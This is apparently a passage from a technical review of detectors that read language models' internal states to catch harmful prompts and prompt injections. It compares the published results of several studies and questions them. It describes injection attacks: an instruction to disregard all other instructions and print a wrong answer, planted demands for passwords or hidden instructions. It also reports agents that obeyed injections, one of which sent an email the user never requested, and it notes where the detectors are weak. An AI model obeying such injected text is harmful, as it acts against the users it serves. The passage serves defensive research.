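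At the last layer, however, average entropy reached an AUROC of 0.912 on Llama and 0.919 on Qwen3 over all six pairs of datasets, within 0.04 of the best result for monotonicity at any layer. These figures come from the paper's appendix, which seems to overstate weak scores somewhat. For example, it lists 0.553 for tau at Gemma's last layer, while the main text lists 0.458. The appendix may have used whichever direction worked better for each pair of datasets. Even so, average entropy is quite informative in two of the three models when measured at the right layer.

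### How much the middle layers matter

Between the 69% position and the last layer, the AUROC of monotonicity fell from 0.759 to 0.567 on Gemma and from 0.941 to 0.865 on Llama. On Qwen3 it barely changed, from 0.941 to 0.929. Tau followed the same pattern, falling by 0.338 on Gemma, 0.080 on Llama and 0.009 on Qwen3.

Nikolenko and colleagues suggest that the last layer suppresses or reorganizes a signal that forms in the middle of the network. This may be true of Gemma, but on Qwen3 the signal is hardly weaker at the last layer. On Llama, the trend weakens towards the output, but average entropy becomes much more informative, so the last layer still separates the two groups of prompts.

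The signal also appears early. On Llama, monotonicity's AUROC was 0.931 at layer 4 of 32 and stayed between 0.926 and 0.947 up to layer 26. A score that works this well at layer 4 may depend mostly on vocabulary and phrasing.

### Benign prompts that look more harmful

Nikolenko and colleagues then replaced the benign prompts with those from *JailbreakBench* (2024), which pairs each of its 100 benign requests with a harmful one on the same topic. For example, one harmful request asks for a business model for a fake charity, and its benign counterpart asks about businesses that have misused donations. The benign requests are meant to show whether a model or defence refuses too often, for instance because it reacts to alarming keywords.

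The average AUROC of monotonicity fell below chance, to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen3 and 0.436 on Gemma. On Llama, a random benign prompt scored as more harmful than a random harmful one in about 65% of pairs.

The result was worst for StrongREJECT, as the figures for Kendall's tau show:

| Harmful prompts, against JailbreakBench's benign ones | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
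| AdvBench | 0.443 | 0.515 | 0.390 |
| HarmBench | 0.388 | 0.457 | 0.369 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.223 | 0.279 | 0.202 |

With 100 prompts in each group, the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.04 or less, so chance could explain the values near 0.5 but not those for StrongREJECT.

Nikolenko and colleagues take this as a sign that the entropy trend reflects a prompt's structure, not whether it is harmful. They call the test a diagnosis of the signal rather than a failure, and describe the score as a comparison with a chosen set of benign prompts, not an absolute detector of malicious content. They also argue that the drop comes from overlap between the two groups and doesn't imply more false alarms in normal use, where most requests are routine.

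If harmful and benign prompts had the same score distribution, the AUROC would be 0.5. At values well below that, the detector would flag a larger share of the benign prompts than of the harmful ones at most thresholds. Reversing the score would not help, because it would lower the AUROC on the other benign prompts from 0.941 to 0.059. To choose the right direction for the score, the operator would have to know in advance which kind of benign prompt to expect.

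The prompts in question are also fairly ordinary. Examples in the paper's appendix ask how to dispose of hazardous medical waste and how to approach immigration authorities after overstaying a visa. A hospital or a legal advice service might receive such questions every day. Some other examples are more debatable. One asks for an email that prompts a user for login credentials, which Nikolenko and colleagues compare to phishing. A few doubtful labels could make the two groups harder to separate, but they wouldn't make the benign group look more harmful overall.

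It is also unclear what structure the score reflects. Nikolenko and colleagues describe JailbreakBench's benign prompts as adversarially crafted to resemble harmful ones, but these prompts share a topic with harmful requests and have no jailbreak wrapper. WildJailbreak is a better source of jailbreak-like structure. According to *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), it includes benign prompts that resemble harmful ones. If the score detected jailbreak-like structure, WildJailbreak's benign prompts should have been hard to separate from harmful requests, but they were the easiest to separate.

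### Prompt length as an explanation

A simpler possibility is that the score mostly detects short prompts. The four JailbreakBench examples in the appendix are 8 to 11 words long, while WildJailbreak's benign prompts may be much longer. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a set of these benign prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, which are usually longer than direct requests. If Nikolenko and colleagues used prompts like these, token count alone could have separated many of them from short harmful requests.

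Monotonicity can depend on length for a mathematical reason. The paper's main text defines it with a formula that counts steps, but the appendix defines it as the upward changes relative to the total variation, which gives large changes more weight. The published examples fit the appendix better. For instance, the request for an email about login credentials has a monotonicity of 0.297, and no fraction of the ten or so steps in such a short prompt rounds to that number.

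If the sizes of the changes count, the share of downward change simplifies. The falls minus the rises equal the net fall from the first entropy to the last, and the falls plus the rises equal the total variation, so

$$\mathrm{mono}_{\downarrow} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{H_1 - H_n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}|H_{i+1}-H_i|}\right).$$

In the invented trace, the net fall is 1.9 and the total variation is 2.7, which gives a score of 0.85. Suppose the entropy of a much longer prompt also starts at 5.0 and ends at 3.1, but takes 200 steps of the same average size to get there. Its total variation is 135, and its score is 0.51 only because it is longer. Each further token adds to the total variation, while the net fall cannot keep growing, so the scores of long prompts tend towards 0.5 whatever their content.

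Kendall's tau is less sensitive to length but still depends on it. If only the first entropy is unusually high and the others vary without any trend, tau averages $-2/n$ for a trace of $n$ values, which is −0.4 for 5 values and −0.01 for 200.

If WildJailbreak's benign prompts are long, length would explain why they were so easy to tell from harmful requests and why JailbreakBench's were not. It would also explain the very low results for StrongREJECT if its requests tend to be longer than JailbreakBench's benign prompts. In the appendix, even the highest entropy in a prompt, measured after Llama's first layer, had an AUROC of 0.930. This would be expected if length separates the datasets, because a longer prompt has more chances to contain a high value.

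But length can't fully explain the detector's performance. The average entropy of just the first three tokens had an AUROC of 0.920 on Qwen3 and 0.773 on Llama at the 69% position. Later tokens can't change this average, so it can't reflect a harmful request that comes after the first three tokens. "Who is the" would get the same score whether the next word was "murderer" or "author". Harmful and benign prompts in these datasets probably tend to open with different phrases, which could also help the detector separate them.

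Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that prompt length, tokenization and linguistic ambiguity all affect entropy. They did not compare their scores with detectors based on the prompt's length or its words, and they list both comparisons as future work.

### Opposite directions in different models

Harmful prompts were associated with falling entropy in Llama and Qwen3 but rising entropy in Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues estimated the direction for each model on held-out data and then kept it fixed. The method therefore needs some labelled prompts, although it involves no training. The researchers warn that further training could change a model's direction, so an operator might need to estimate it again. With the wrong direction, Llama's score would fall from 0.941 to 0.059.

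Prompt length may explain why entropy rises in some models and falls in others. Entropy will fall in a model where it starts high and rise in one where it starts low, and either trend will be strongest in short prompts. If the trend instead reflected harmful intent, we would still need to explain why intent has opposite effects in different models.

The way the entropy is calculated might also contribute. The formula in *What Intermediate Layers Know* leaves out the logit lens's normalization step, which *TriLens* (2026) keeps when it uses entropy to detect false statements by a model. If the code leaves it out too, the entropy depends on the size of the hidden state as well as on which tokens it favours. For example, doubling the middle-layer logits of the invented model from 0.5, 2.0 and 0 to 1.0, 4.0 and 0 leaves "cannot" in first place but lowers the entropy from 0.75 to 0.27. A trend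 in entropy could then partly reflect a trend in the size of the hidden states, which may well differ between models. The logit lens also has known distortions in middle layers, and Nikolenko and colleagues recommend trying a tuned lens.

### Direct requests and base models

The paper's title refers to detecting jailbreaks, but most of its harmful prompts are undisguised requests. Nikolenko and colleagues describe their result more narrowly in one place, as separating harmful requests from benign ones. They also didn't check whether any prompt led a model to give a harmful answer. The results therefore can't be compared with SALO's detection rates for attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN.

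A jailbreak that wraps a request in a persona or a story makes the prompt longer. If the score mainly reflects length, it could rate the longer prompt as less harmful than the plain request. WildJailbreak contains both harmful and benign jailbreak-style prompts, so comparing the two within that dataset, ideally matched by length, would have been a more relevant test.

The choice of models also limits the results. The versions that Nikolenko and colleagues name, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* and Google's *gemma 7b*, are base models, and each developer publishes a separate instruction-trained version. Only the third model had further training after pre-training, according to Qwen. Two of the three models therefore had no refusal training for a jailbreak to get around.

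The results still have value, since Zhou and colleagues found that classifiers could separate harmful from harmless prompts in base models about as well as in chat models. Llama and Qwen3 had the same average AUROC, although only Qwen3 had post-training, so the entropy trend probably doesn't come from a conflict between a request and a model's safety training. It is still unknown what the trend looks like when a model is about to refuse. Nikolenko and colleagues propose to study this in aligned models, using records of which prompts those models refused.

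They also intend to compare the method with probes, the refusal direction and detectors that read only the model's output. In the last group, *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) found that models are less confident about the first token of their reply when the prompt is a jailbreak than when it is benign. Measuring that confidence requires no access to the middle layers, so an entropy trend would have to do clearly better to justify reading them. The first comparison should be with the number of tokens in the prompt, because if length alone had an AUROC near 0.94 on the same datasets, the entropy trend could add little.

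## Detecting prompt injection from unusual prediction trajectories

A prompt injection such as the hidden request for a poem about cheese may involve neither harm nor refusal, so the detectors described so far may miss it. An anomaly detector can still catch it because it needs no description of the attack. Researchers fit the detector only to normal prompts, and it flags any prompt that differs too much from them.

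In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tried to detect prompt injection from prediction trajectories. Their detector was almost perfect on five of nine tasks and much weaker on the other four. A simpler detector that used no lens did at least as well on eight of the nine, so the trajectories themselves may not have contributed much.

### From a trajectory to a list of numbers

Suppose the library uses its chatbot to label readers' reviews as "positive" or "negative". At the last position of each prompt, a lens gives both words a log-probability at every layer. For tasks with two possible answers, Belrose and colleagues recorded the difference at each layer:

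$$x_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{positive}) - \log p_\ell(\text{negative}).$$

For tasks with more than two possible answers, they recorded the log-probability of each answer at each layer. They tested Pythia 12B, which has 36 layers, so a task with three options gives 3 × 36 = 108 numbers per prompt, and a task with two options gives 36, one per layer. These numbers form the prompt's feature vector.

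The vector leaves out all tokens except the answer options. With two options, the softmax denominator cancels and only the difference between their logits remains, so the vector doesn't show how probable the two answers are overall. If an injection made the chatbot write a poem instead of a label, this difference might not change at all.

A simple example uses only a middle layer and the final one. Three positive reviews have values of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 at the middle layer, and all three have 2.0 at the final layer. Three negative reviews have the same values with a minus sign. A seventh review praises a novel but contains an instruction to answer "negative", which the chatbot follows. Its value is 1.5 at the middle layer and −2.0 at the final layer.

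Each of these values is normal for its layer, and "negative" is an ordinary output. Only the combination is unusual, because no normal review produces a prediction that favors one label in the middle layer and the other at the end. A detector could flag this without knowing which label is correct.

### Scoring a new prompt

Belrose and colleagues used two standard anomaly detectors with their default settings. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares a prompt's distance from its nearest neighbours with the distances around those neighbours. Leaving out a smoothing step, the score is

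$$r(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N(x)}\|x-o\|, \qquad \mathrm{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N(x)}\frac{r(x)}{r(o)},$$

where $N(x)$ contains the $k$ normal prompts closest to $x$. A score near 1 means that the prompt lies about as close to its neighbours as they do to theirs. A higher score means that it is more isolated.

With $k = 2$, the nearest neighbours of the seventh review are two of the negative reviews, at distances of 2.9 and 3.0, so its average distance is 2.95. The average distances for those two reviews are only 0.15 and 0.10. The score is therefore the average of 2.95/0.15 and 2.95/0.10, or about 25, and the detector flags the review.

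The isolation forest consists of many random trees. Each tree picks one of the numbers in the feature vector and a random cut point within its range, divides the normal prompts at that point, and repeats this until every prompt is alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth. A new prompt then follows the same cuts. Unusual prompts tend to end up alone after only a few, so the score is

$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar{m}(x)/c(n)},$$

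where $\bar{m}(x)$ is the average number of cuts that the prompt passes through and $c(n)$ is the number expected for a tree built from $n$ prompts. With 256 prompts, $c(n)$ is about 10.2. A prompt that passes through 3 cuts scores 0.82, and one that passes through 10.2 scores 0.5.

The isolation forest would miss the seventh review. A cut at the middle layer puts it with the positive reviews. Because those all have the same final value, no further cut uses the final layer, and the review looks like any other positive one. Similarly, a cut at the final layer puts it with the negative reviews. In the 2023 experiment, LOF did at least as well as the isolation forest on eight of the nine tasks when both used the tuned lens.

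### The original experiment on Pythia

Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B, a base model, multiple-choice questions with and without an injection. The injection was an instruction to disregard all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. Its wording was always the same except for that answer, which the researchers picked at random from the incorrect options. They fitted the detectors to normal prompts and tested them on other normal prompts and on injected ones.

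The table shows how the injection affected accuracy, followed by the AUROC of three detectors. The two detectors with a lens use LOF, and the one without a lens, in the last column, uses a Mahalanobis distance.

| Task | Subject | Accuracy, normal → injected | Tuned lens | Logit lens | No lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 67.1% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
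| QNLI | Whether a text answers a question | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 60.7% → 6.5% | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | Opinions in film reviews | 82.9% → 49.1% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder science questions | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier science questions | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| MC TACO | Common sense about time | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
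| SciQ | Science questions | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly on the first five tasks. But a normal prompt scored as more suspicious than an injected one in about 27% of random pairs on ARC-Easy and about 36% on SciQ. A detector that ranks prompts this poorly would be of little practical use on its own.

The tuned lens did much better than the logit lens on four of the five easy tasks, but the size of the gap depended on the detector. On BoolQ with LOF, the tuned lens had an AUROC of 1.00 and the logit lens had 0.61. With the isolation forest, they had 0.99 and 0.89.

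### A baseline with one layer and no lens

The detector in the last column reads the hidden state at the middle layer. It builds on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector $h$ lies from the average of the normal ones:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average normal hidden state and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. For example, suppose a hidden state has two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The vector (1, 1) has a distance of 1.0, while (1, −1) has a distance of 4.5 because the two numbers normally have the same sign.

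Belrose and colleagues used a variant, the simplified relative Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to unusual combinations of numbers than to numbers that are unusual on their own. It matched the tuned lens on six tasks, beat it on MC TACO and SciQ, and did worse only on ARC-Challenge. It also needs no lens or list of answer options.

The trajectories leave out information that the hidden states contain, most clearly on MC TACO. A single hidden state was enough to separate injected prompts from normal ones perfectly, but the answer probabilities across all layers gave an AUROC of only 0.68, or 0.74 with the isolation forest. The fall in the F1 score shows that the injection changed the model's answers, but these detectors must still have scored many of the resulting trajectories as normal.

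Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, since the baseline uses all the numbers in one hidden state and the trajectory uses a few numbers from every layer, but they report no test of a combined detector. The baseline may also do less well on other problems. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) looked for cases where a model had switched to a faulty way of answering. In preliminary tests, the baseline's variant of the Mahalanobis distance performed poorly compared with the ordinary version.

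### The replication on GPT-2 and LLaMA

Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the experiment with OmniLens, their smaller version of the tuned lens. They tested GPT-2 and two instruction-trained models, LLaMA-3-8B and LLaMA-3-70B, and added a tenth task, the logic questions of LogiQA. The table gives average AUROCs with LOF. The "easy" tasks are the five on which the tuned lens was almost perfect in 2023. The averages for the other five were calculated from the published averages for the easy five and for all ten.

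| Model | Lens | Five easy tasks | Other five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Logit lens | 0.995 | 0.69 |
| GPT-2 | OmniLens | 0.997 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 | Full tuned lens | 0.992 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Logit lens | 0.995 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | OmniLens | 0.997 | 0.79 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Full tuned lens | 0.997 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | Logit lens | 0.999 | 0.73 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | OmniLens | 0.997 | 0.78 |

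Detection on the easy tasks was again near-perfect for all three models, but this time the plain logit lens did just as well. Pettyjohn and colleagues suggest that its poor results in 2023 were specific to Pythia models. This is plausible, because Belrose and colleagues found two outlier dimensions in Pythia 12B that dominate the variation in its hidden states from layer 4 onwards, and such outliers can distort the logit lens.

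However, Pettyjohn and colleagues used a different model instead of rerunning the experiment on Pythia, and they also rescaled every feature to the same spread before fitting the detectors, a step that Belrose and colleagues don't mention. LOF relies on distances, so without rescaling, a few layers with widely varying values could dominate the result. The isolation forest splits on one feature at a time, so scale doesn't affect it. In 2023, it did better than LOF on six of the nine tasks when both used the logit lens, as one would expect if scale was part of the problem. Scale can't have been the whole problem, since the tuned lens also beat the logit lens on most tasks with the isolation forest.

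At 70 billion parameters, OmniLens did better than the logit lens on some of the knowledge tasks (ARC, SciQ and LogiQA). Its AUROC was 0.80 on ARC-Easy and 0.67 on SciQ, compared with 0.68 and 0.56 for the logit lens. Each task had only 200 examples, half of which were used to fit the detector, so each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04. The differences are probably real but could be much smaller than measured. At eight billion parameters, the logit lens had the higher average, so the results don't favour trained lenses in general.

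Neither experiment tested whether an injection disturbs a model's intermediate processing before it disturbs the output, although Pettyjohn and colleagues describe the 2023 study as showing this. If true, it would be a good reason to monitor the middle layers. The detectors take in all the layers at once, and the replication also adds the model's final prediction to the feature vector. Comparing them with a detector that used only the final prediction would show how much the earlier layers contribute, but neither paper reports one. The replication also doesn't report the Mahalanobis baseline.

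### Attack success as an explanation

Belrose and colleagues observed that detection was nearly perfect where the attack pushed accuracy well below random guessing, and weaker where the attack only partly succeeded. One would expect this if the trajectory changes because the model follows the injection, rather than because the prompt contains extra text. If so, the detector would flag only injections that the model follows.

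SST-2 and MC TACO fit this explanation badly. SST-2 has only two possible answers, so a model that always followed the injection would have an accuracy of zero. Pythia still answered correctly 49.1% of the time under injection, but the AUROC was 1.00, so the detector must have found nearly all the failed attacks too. On MC TACO, the attack almost eliminated correct answers, as measured by the F1 score, but the tuned lens detected it poorly.

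The replication gives further reason to doubt that detection depends on whether the attack succeeds. The attack changed the answer to the planted one in a median of 93% of examples per task on LLaMA-3-8B and 100% on LLaMA-3-70B. If successful attacks were easier to detect, detection on the knowledge tasks should have become easy, but it stayed hard for every lens. However, a median of 100% over ten tasks guarantees near-total success on only about six of them, so the attack could have failed on exactly the four knowledge tasks. Success rates for each task would settle the matter, and separate AUROCs for successful and failed attacks, as in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), would be even better.

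Recognizing the injected sentence can't be the whole explanation either. The wording was the same in all nine original tasks, yet the Mahalanobis baseline scored 1.00 on six of them and between 0.57 and 0.75 on the three sets of science questions.

Another possible explanation is that normal prompts vary more in some tasks than in others. Every BoolQ question has the same two possible answers, "yes" and "no", so normal trajectories may look similar. Science questions have different answers, such as the names of organs or gases, whose log-probabilities can differ for many reasons unrelated to an attack. Suppose an injection raises a reading by 3. If normal readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, this reading alone gives an AUROC of nearly 1.00. If the standard deviation is 3, the same change gives only 0.76.

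This would explain the weak results on knowledge tasks even when the attack succeeds, but not the MC TACO result, since MC TACO usually has a fixed pair of answers too. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the science questions fixed answer labels, such as A to D, and checking whether detection improves.

Johnston and colleagues also found that results depended heavily on the task. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt named one group of characters and to use a faulty rule when it named another. They fitted detectors to easy questions from the first group and tested them on hard questions from both. The detectors did better than chance on average, but Johnston and colleagues concluded that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks". Datasets that were easy for one detector tended to be easy for the others, and results for the Mahalanobis distance and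 LOF correlated at 0.97. Changing the scoring rule may therefore help little on a task where normal and anomalous cases overlap.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), on which that study built, used something closer to a prediction trajectory. It combined the outputs of probes at every layer into one feature vector and measured the vector's Mahalanobis distance from trusted examples. Probes could therefore replace the lens in this kind of detector, although training them requires labels.

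### Agents without answer options

An assistant that summarizes web pages has no list of permitted answers. A detector could instead track the probabilities of likely opening words, but a summary of a soup recipe and an injected request for a poem about cheese might both produce responses that begin with "Here". The predictions decoded at the end of the prompt would then look normal, even though the assistant was about to follow the injection.

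An agent's task of choosing among a few tools, such as searching a calendar or sending an email, is closer to a multiple-choice test, and the tool names could serve as the answer options. An injection that changed which tool the agent used might then show up in the trajectory, but one that only changed an email's recipient would not affect that choice.

In both experiments, the attacker also wanted one of the answers that the detector was tracking. The injected text came at the end of the prompt or just before the cue for the answer, close to the position that the lens read. An instruction in the middle of a long document may leave a weaker trace there. The injections used a single wording, so the experiments can't show whether the detectors would find others. The normal prompts didn't include a harmless added instruction, such as a request to answer in one word, so the detectors may have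 reacted partly to the presence of any late instruction.

Later anomaly detectors work without answer options by comparing hidden states directly. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) applies the idea to jailbreaks. At each layer, the method sorts a set of benign and malicious reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and records the rank of the nearest benign one. An anomaly detector then checks whether the sequence of ranks is typical of benign prompts. Jailbreaks from the AutoDAN method tended to lie closer to malicious prompts in shallow layers and closer to benign ones in deeper layers. *JailbreakLens* reported the reverse pattern for AutoDAN in Llama 2 7B. The detector flags any unusual sequence, so it doesn't depend on which pattern is right, but it does need examples of malicious prompts.

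For prompt injection, the closest test to an assistant's real work comes from Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. Their method looks at what each layer adds to the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, $\delta_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$, and measures how unusual that addition is:

$$s_\ell = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{\delta_{\ell,j}-\mu_{\ell,j}}{\sigma_{\ell,j}}\right)^2},$$

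where $\mu_{\ell,j}$ and $\sigma_{\ell,j}$ are the average and standard deviation of the $j$-th number over normal prompts. This gives one score per layer. The method rescales these scores and combines them into a single Mahalanobis distance, so a 32-layer model needs only 32 numbers per prompt. Min and colleagues compared 16 possible signals on Llama-3, including one from the logit lens, and found that the layer differences separated the cases best. That comparison used models with hidden triggers rather than prompt injections.

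They then tested four models as email assistants and as assistants for questions about code. Each of 100 emails and 100 code questions had a normal version, a version with an injected instruction to do a different, harmless task, and a version with injected malicious code. The detector found all the harmless instructions and all the malicious code in emails. In code questions, it found 43% of the malicious code on Llama-3-8B, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2-9B and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. Min and colleagues attribute the difference to code standing out in an email but not next to other code. Injected text that resembles its surroundings would therefore be harder to detect, at least in the smaller models.

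Min and colleagues checked whether the detector just reacts to longer prompts. It doesn't seem to, because longer injections raised the score less than shorter ones. In the examples they print, however, the injected instruction is marked by a conspicuous label that the normal versions lack. The label can't explain all the results, since Llama-3 missed more than half of the code injections in code questions. But the perfect results might not hold if the instruction were written as an ordinary sentence in the email.

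The detector also flagged between 13% and 19% of the normal prompts, although Min and colleagues had aimed for 10%. If an assistant read 1,000 ordinary emails a day, the detector would raise about 150 false alarms. Even to reach this rate, the detector needed normal examples from the same kind of task, because a detector fitted to general instructions did not transfer to emails or code questions. An agent that handles email, code and web pages would need a set of normal examples for each, and the detector could mistake any new kind of task for an attack until someone collected normal examples of it.

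## Whether a detector finds the injection or its success

Researchers usually score a prompt-injection detector by how well it separates inputs that contain an injection from inputs that don't. An operator may care more about whether the model will obey the injection. An input can contain an injection that the model ignores, and strong models ignore injected instructions most of the time.

### Presence, recognition, influence and compromise

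In the soup recipe example, the injection is present because the web page contains an instruction to write a poem about cheese, whatever the model does with it. The model recognizes the injection if it represents the instruction as suspicious, or as coming from someone other than the user. The injection has influence if it changes how the model computes its reply, for example by drawing attention away from the user's request. It compromises the model if the model writes the poem.

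Anyone can check presence and compromise by reading the page and the reply. Recognition and influence happen inside the model, so researchers have to infer them from hidden states, attention or the model's written reasoning.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey of the security firm Operant AI describe several cases where a model received an injection but did not obey it. They asked Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it to summarize a conversation about password storage that contained a planted order to list every user's password. The model described the order as a jailbreak attempt in its summary and did not carry it out. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B received meeting notes with a planted demand for its hidden instructions. It declined the demand, then offered to summarize the meeting. The user had never asked for the hidden instructions, so the injection influenced the reply even though it did not compromise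 the model.

### Recognition without resistance

A model can recognize an injection without mentioning it. Gupta and Tembey recount an example from Gurnee and colleagues, who applied the Jacobian lens to Claude Opus 4.5 after it received suspicious search results. The lens showed that the model had identified the results as a prompt injection, although this never appeared in its output. Because the lens isn't limited to the next token, the word "injection" can appear in a reading even if the model isn't about to write it. This single example doesn't show how often silent recognition occurs.

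A model that recognizes an injection won't necessarily resist it, either. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, ran eight open models as agents on tasks such as banking and travel planning. They trained linear probes on the hidden state just before each of the agent's turns. A turn counted as exposed if the latest tool result contained an injection, whether or not the agent obeyed it. At each model's best layer, the probes detected exposure with an AUROC of at least 0.934, even when the tasks, attacks and system instructions were all new.

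Dong and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge how Qwen3-8B responded to injections in 634 turns where the probe had correctly detected one. In 298 turns (47.0%), the model recognized the risk in its written reasoning but did not defend itself effectively. In 196 (30.9%), it never considered the risk in its reasoning. In the remaining 140 (22.1%), it both rejected the injected instruction in its reasoning and took a safe action.

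The first two groups are not a count of successful attacks, because the judge saw one turn at a time and an agent can still avoid the attacker's goal later. Of the 140 safe turns, 92.9% came from runs in which the attack eventually failed, and these made up 47.8% of all the turns from such runs, so about 142 of the other 494 turns also came from failed attacks. The turns also came from two of the hardest settings for a model that is easy to attack, so the percentages may not apply to other models.

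In a later experiment, the researchers started the model's reasoning with a reminder that the tool output was untrusted. In one case, the user had asked for a French restaurant in Paris that opens on Sundays. After the reminder, the model chose a suitable café in its reasoning, but its next action was to send an email the user had not requested.

### Five signals on the same attacks

Gupta and Tembey compared five internal signals on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts for each model. Every prompt consisted of a user's task followed by external content, such as a support ticket. An attack counted as successful only if the reply materially did what the injected text asked. Quoting, translating or refusing the injection did not count. A language model judged each reply twice, and a further pass settled doubtful cases. The attacks succeeded 800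 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma. The researchers fixed all the detectors before they sorted the scores by outcome.

PIShield is a linear probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones. *PIShield* (2025) describes its target as instruction-like content in untrusted data, so the probe was not designed specifically to detect whether an injection succeeds.

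Attention Tracker, introduced in *Attention Tracker* (2024), uses attention heads that attend less to the user's task when a prompt contains an injection. In the version that Gupta and Tembey tested, the score is

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}\frac{A_k^{\text{task}}}{A_k^{\text{task}}+A_k^{\text{ext}}},$$

where $S$ is the set of selected heads, and $A_k^{\text{task}}$ and $A_k^{\text{ext}}$ are the amounts of attention that head $k$ gives to the task and to the external content from the last prompt token. A head that gives 0.3 to the task and 0.1 to the external content contributes 0.25. If an injection reverses these amounts, the head contributes 0.75. The researchers chose the heads with 30 normal sentences and 30 simple synthetic injections.

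The role signal comes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), which uses probes to estimate whether a model represents text as a system message, a user's message, tool output or the model's own words. Ye et al. trained the probes on identical web text placed in each role, so the topic couldn't reveal the role. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the model's representation of the injected text least resembled a user's message, and 70% of the time when it most resembled one. Gupta and Tembey instead measured how much the external content resembled a system message.

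The exposure probe follows the design of Dong and colleagues. The researchers trained it on agent turns with and without an injection in the latest tool result, then applied it unchanged to the new prompts.

The fifth detector is a probe whose inputs are readings from the Jacobian lens. The researchers recorded whether words such as "injection", "fraud" and "fake" ranked among the lens's top ten tokens at several positions. They then trained a classifier on summaries of these readings, using as many pairs of clean and injected prompts as for PIShield. Some of the readings come from the first 20 tokens of the reply, so the detector can't give its full score before the model starts to write. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the lens to compare how well models recognize danger, avoids this delay by reading only the last prompt token.

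The table gives each signal's AUROC against the same benign prompts, separately for attacks the model obeyed and attacks it resisted.

| Signal | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, resisted | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role signal | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
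| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

A perfect detector of presence would score 1.0 in every column, while a detector of compromise alone would score 1.0 for obeyed attacks and about 0.5 for resisted ones, because it would treat a resisted attack like a benign prompt. In both models, PIShield and the Jacobian-lens detector were better at finding resisted attacks, and the other three were better at finding obeyed ones. The 95% intervals are at most about ±0.03, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the ten differences.

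On Gemma, the Jacobian-lens detector ranked obeyed attacks above benign prompts barely more often than chance. PIShield did much better, although it uses no tokens from the reply. On Qwen, the lens detector was better than PIShield at detecting obeyed attacks and worse at detecting resisted ones. Decoding hidden states into words therefore had no consistent advantage over training a probe on them directly.

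### How the mix of attacks affects the score

An AUROC for all attacks together hides these differences. If a fraction $q$ of the attacks succeed, it is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{all}} = q\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{obeyed}} + (1-q)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{resisted}}.$$

On Qwen, where 40% of the attacks succeeded, PIShield and Attention Tracker scored almost the same overall, at 0.793 and 0.794. If only 10% had succeeded, PIShield would have scored 0.87 and Attention Tracker 0.72, with no change in either detector.

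The distinction matters because many models now resist most of the attacks in standard tests. In the agent experiments by Dong and colleagues, GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, followed the injection in 0.4% of the runs where it encountered one. An overall AUROC for that model would almost entirely measure how well a detector finds failed attacks.

Separate AUROCs for obeyed and resisted attacks, each measured against benign prompts, don't show how well a score distinguishes the two kinds of attack. Suppose all benign prompts score 0.1, all obeyed attacks 0.6 and all resisted attacks 0.9. Both AUROCs are 1.0, although the detector scores every resisted attack higher than every obeyed one.

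### Why resisted attacks may be easier to detect

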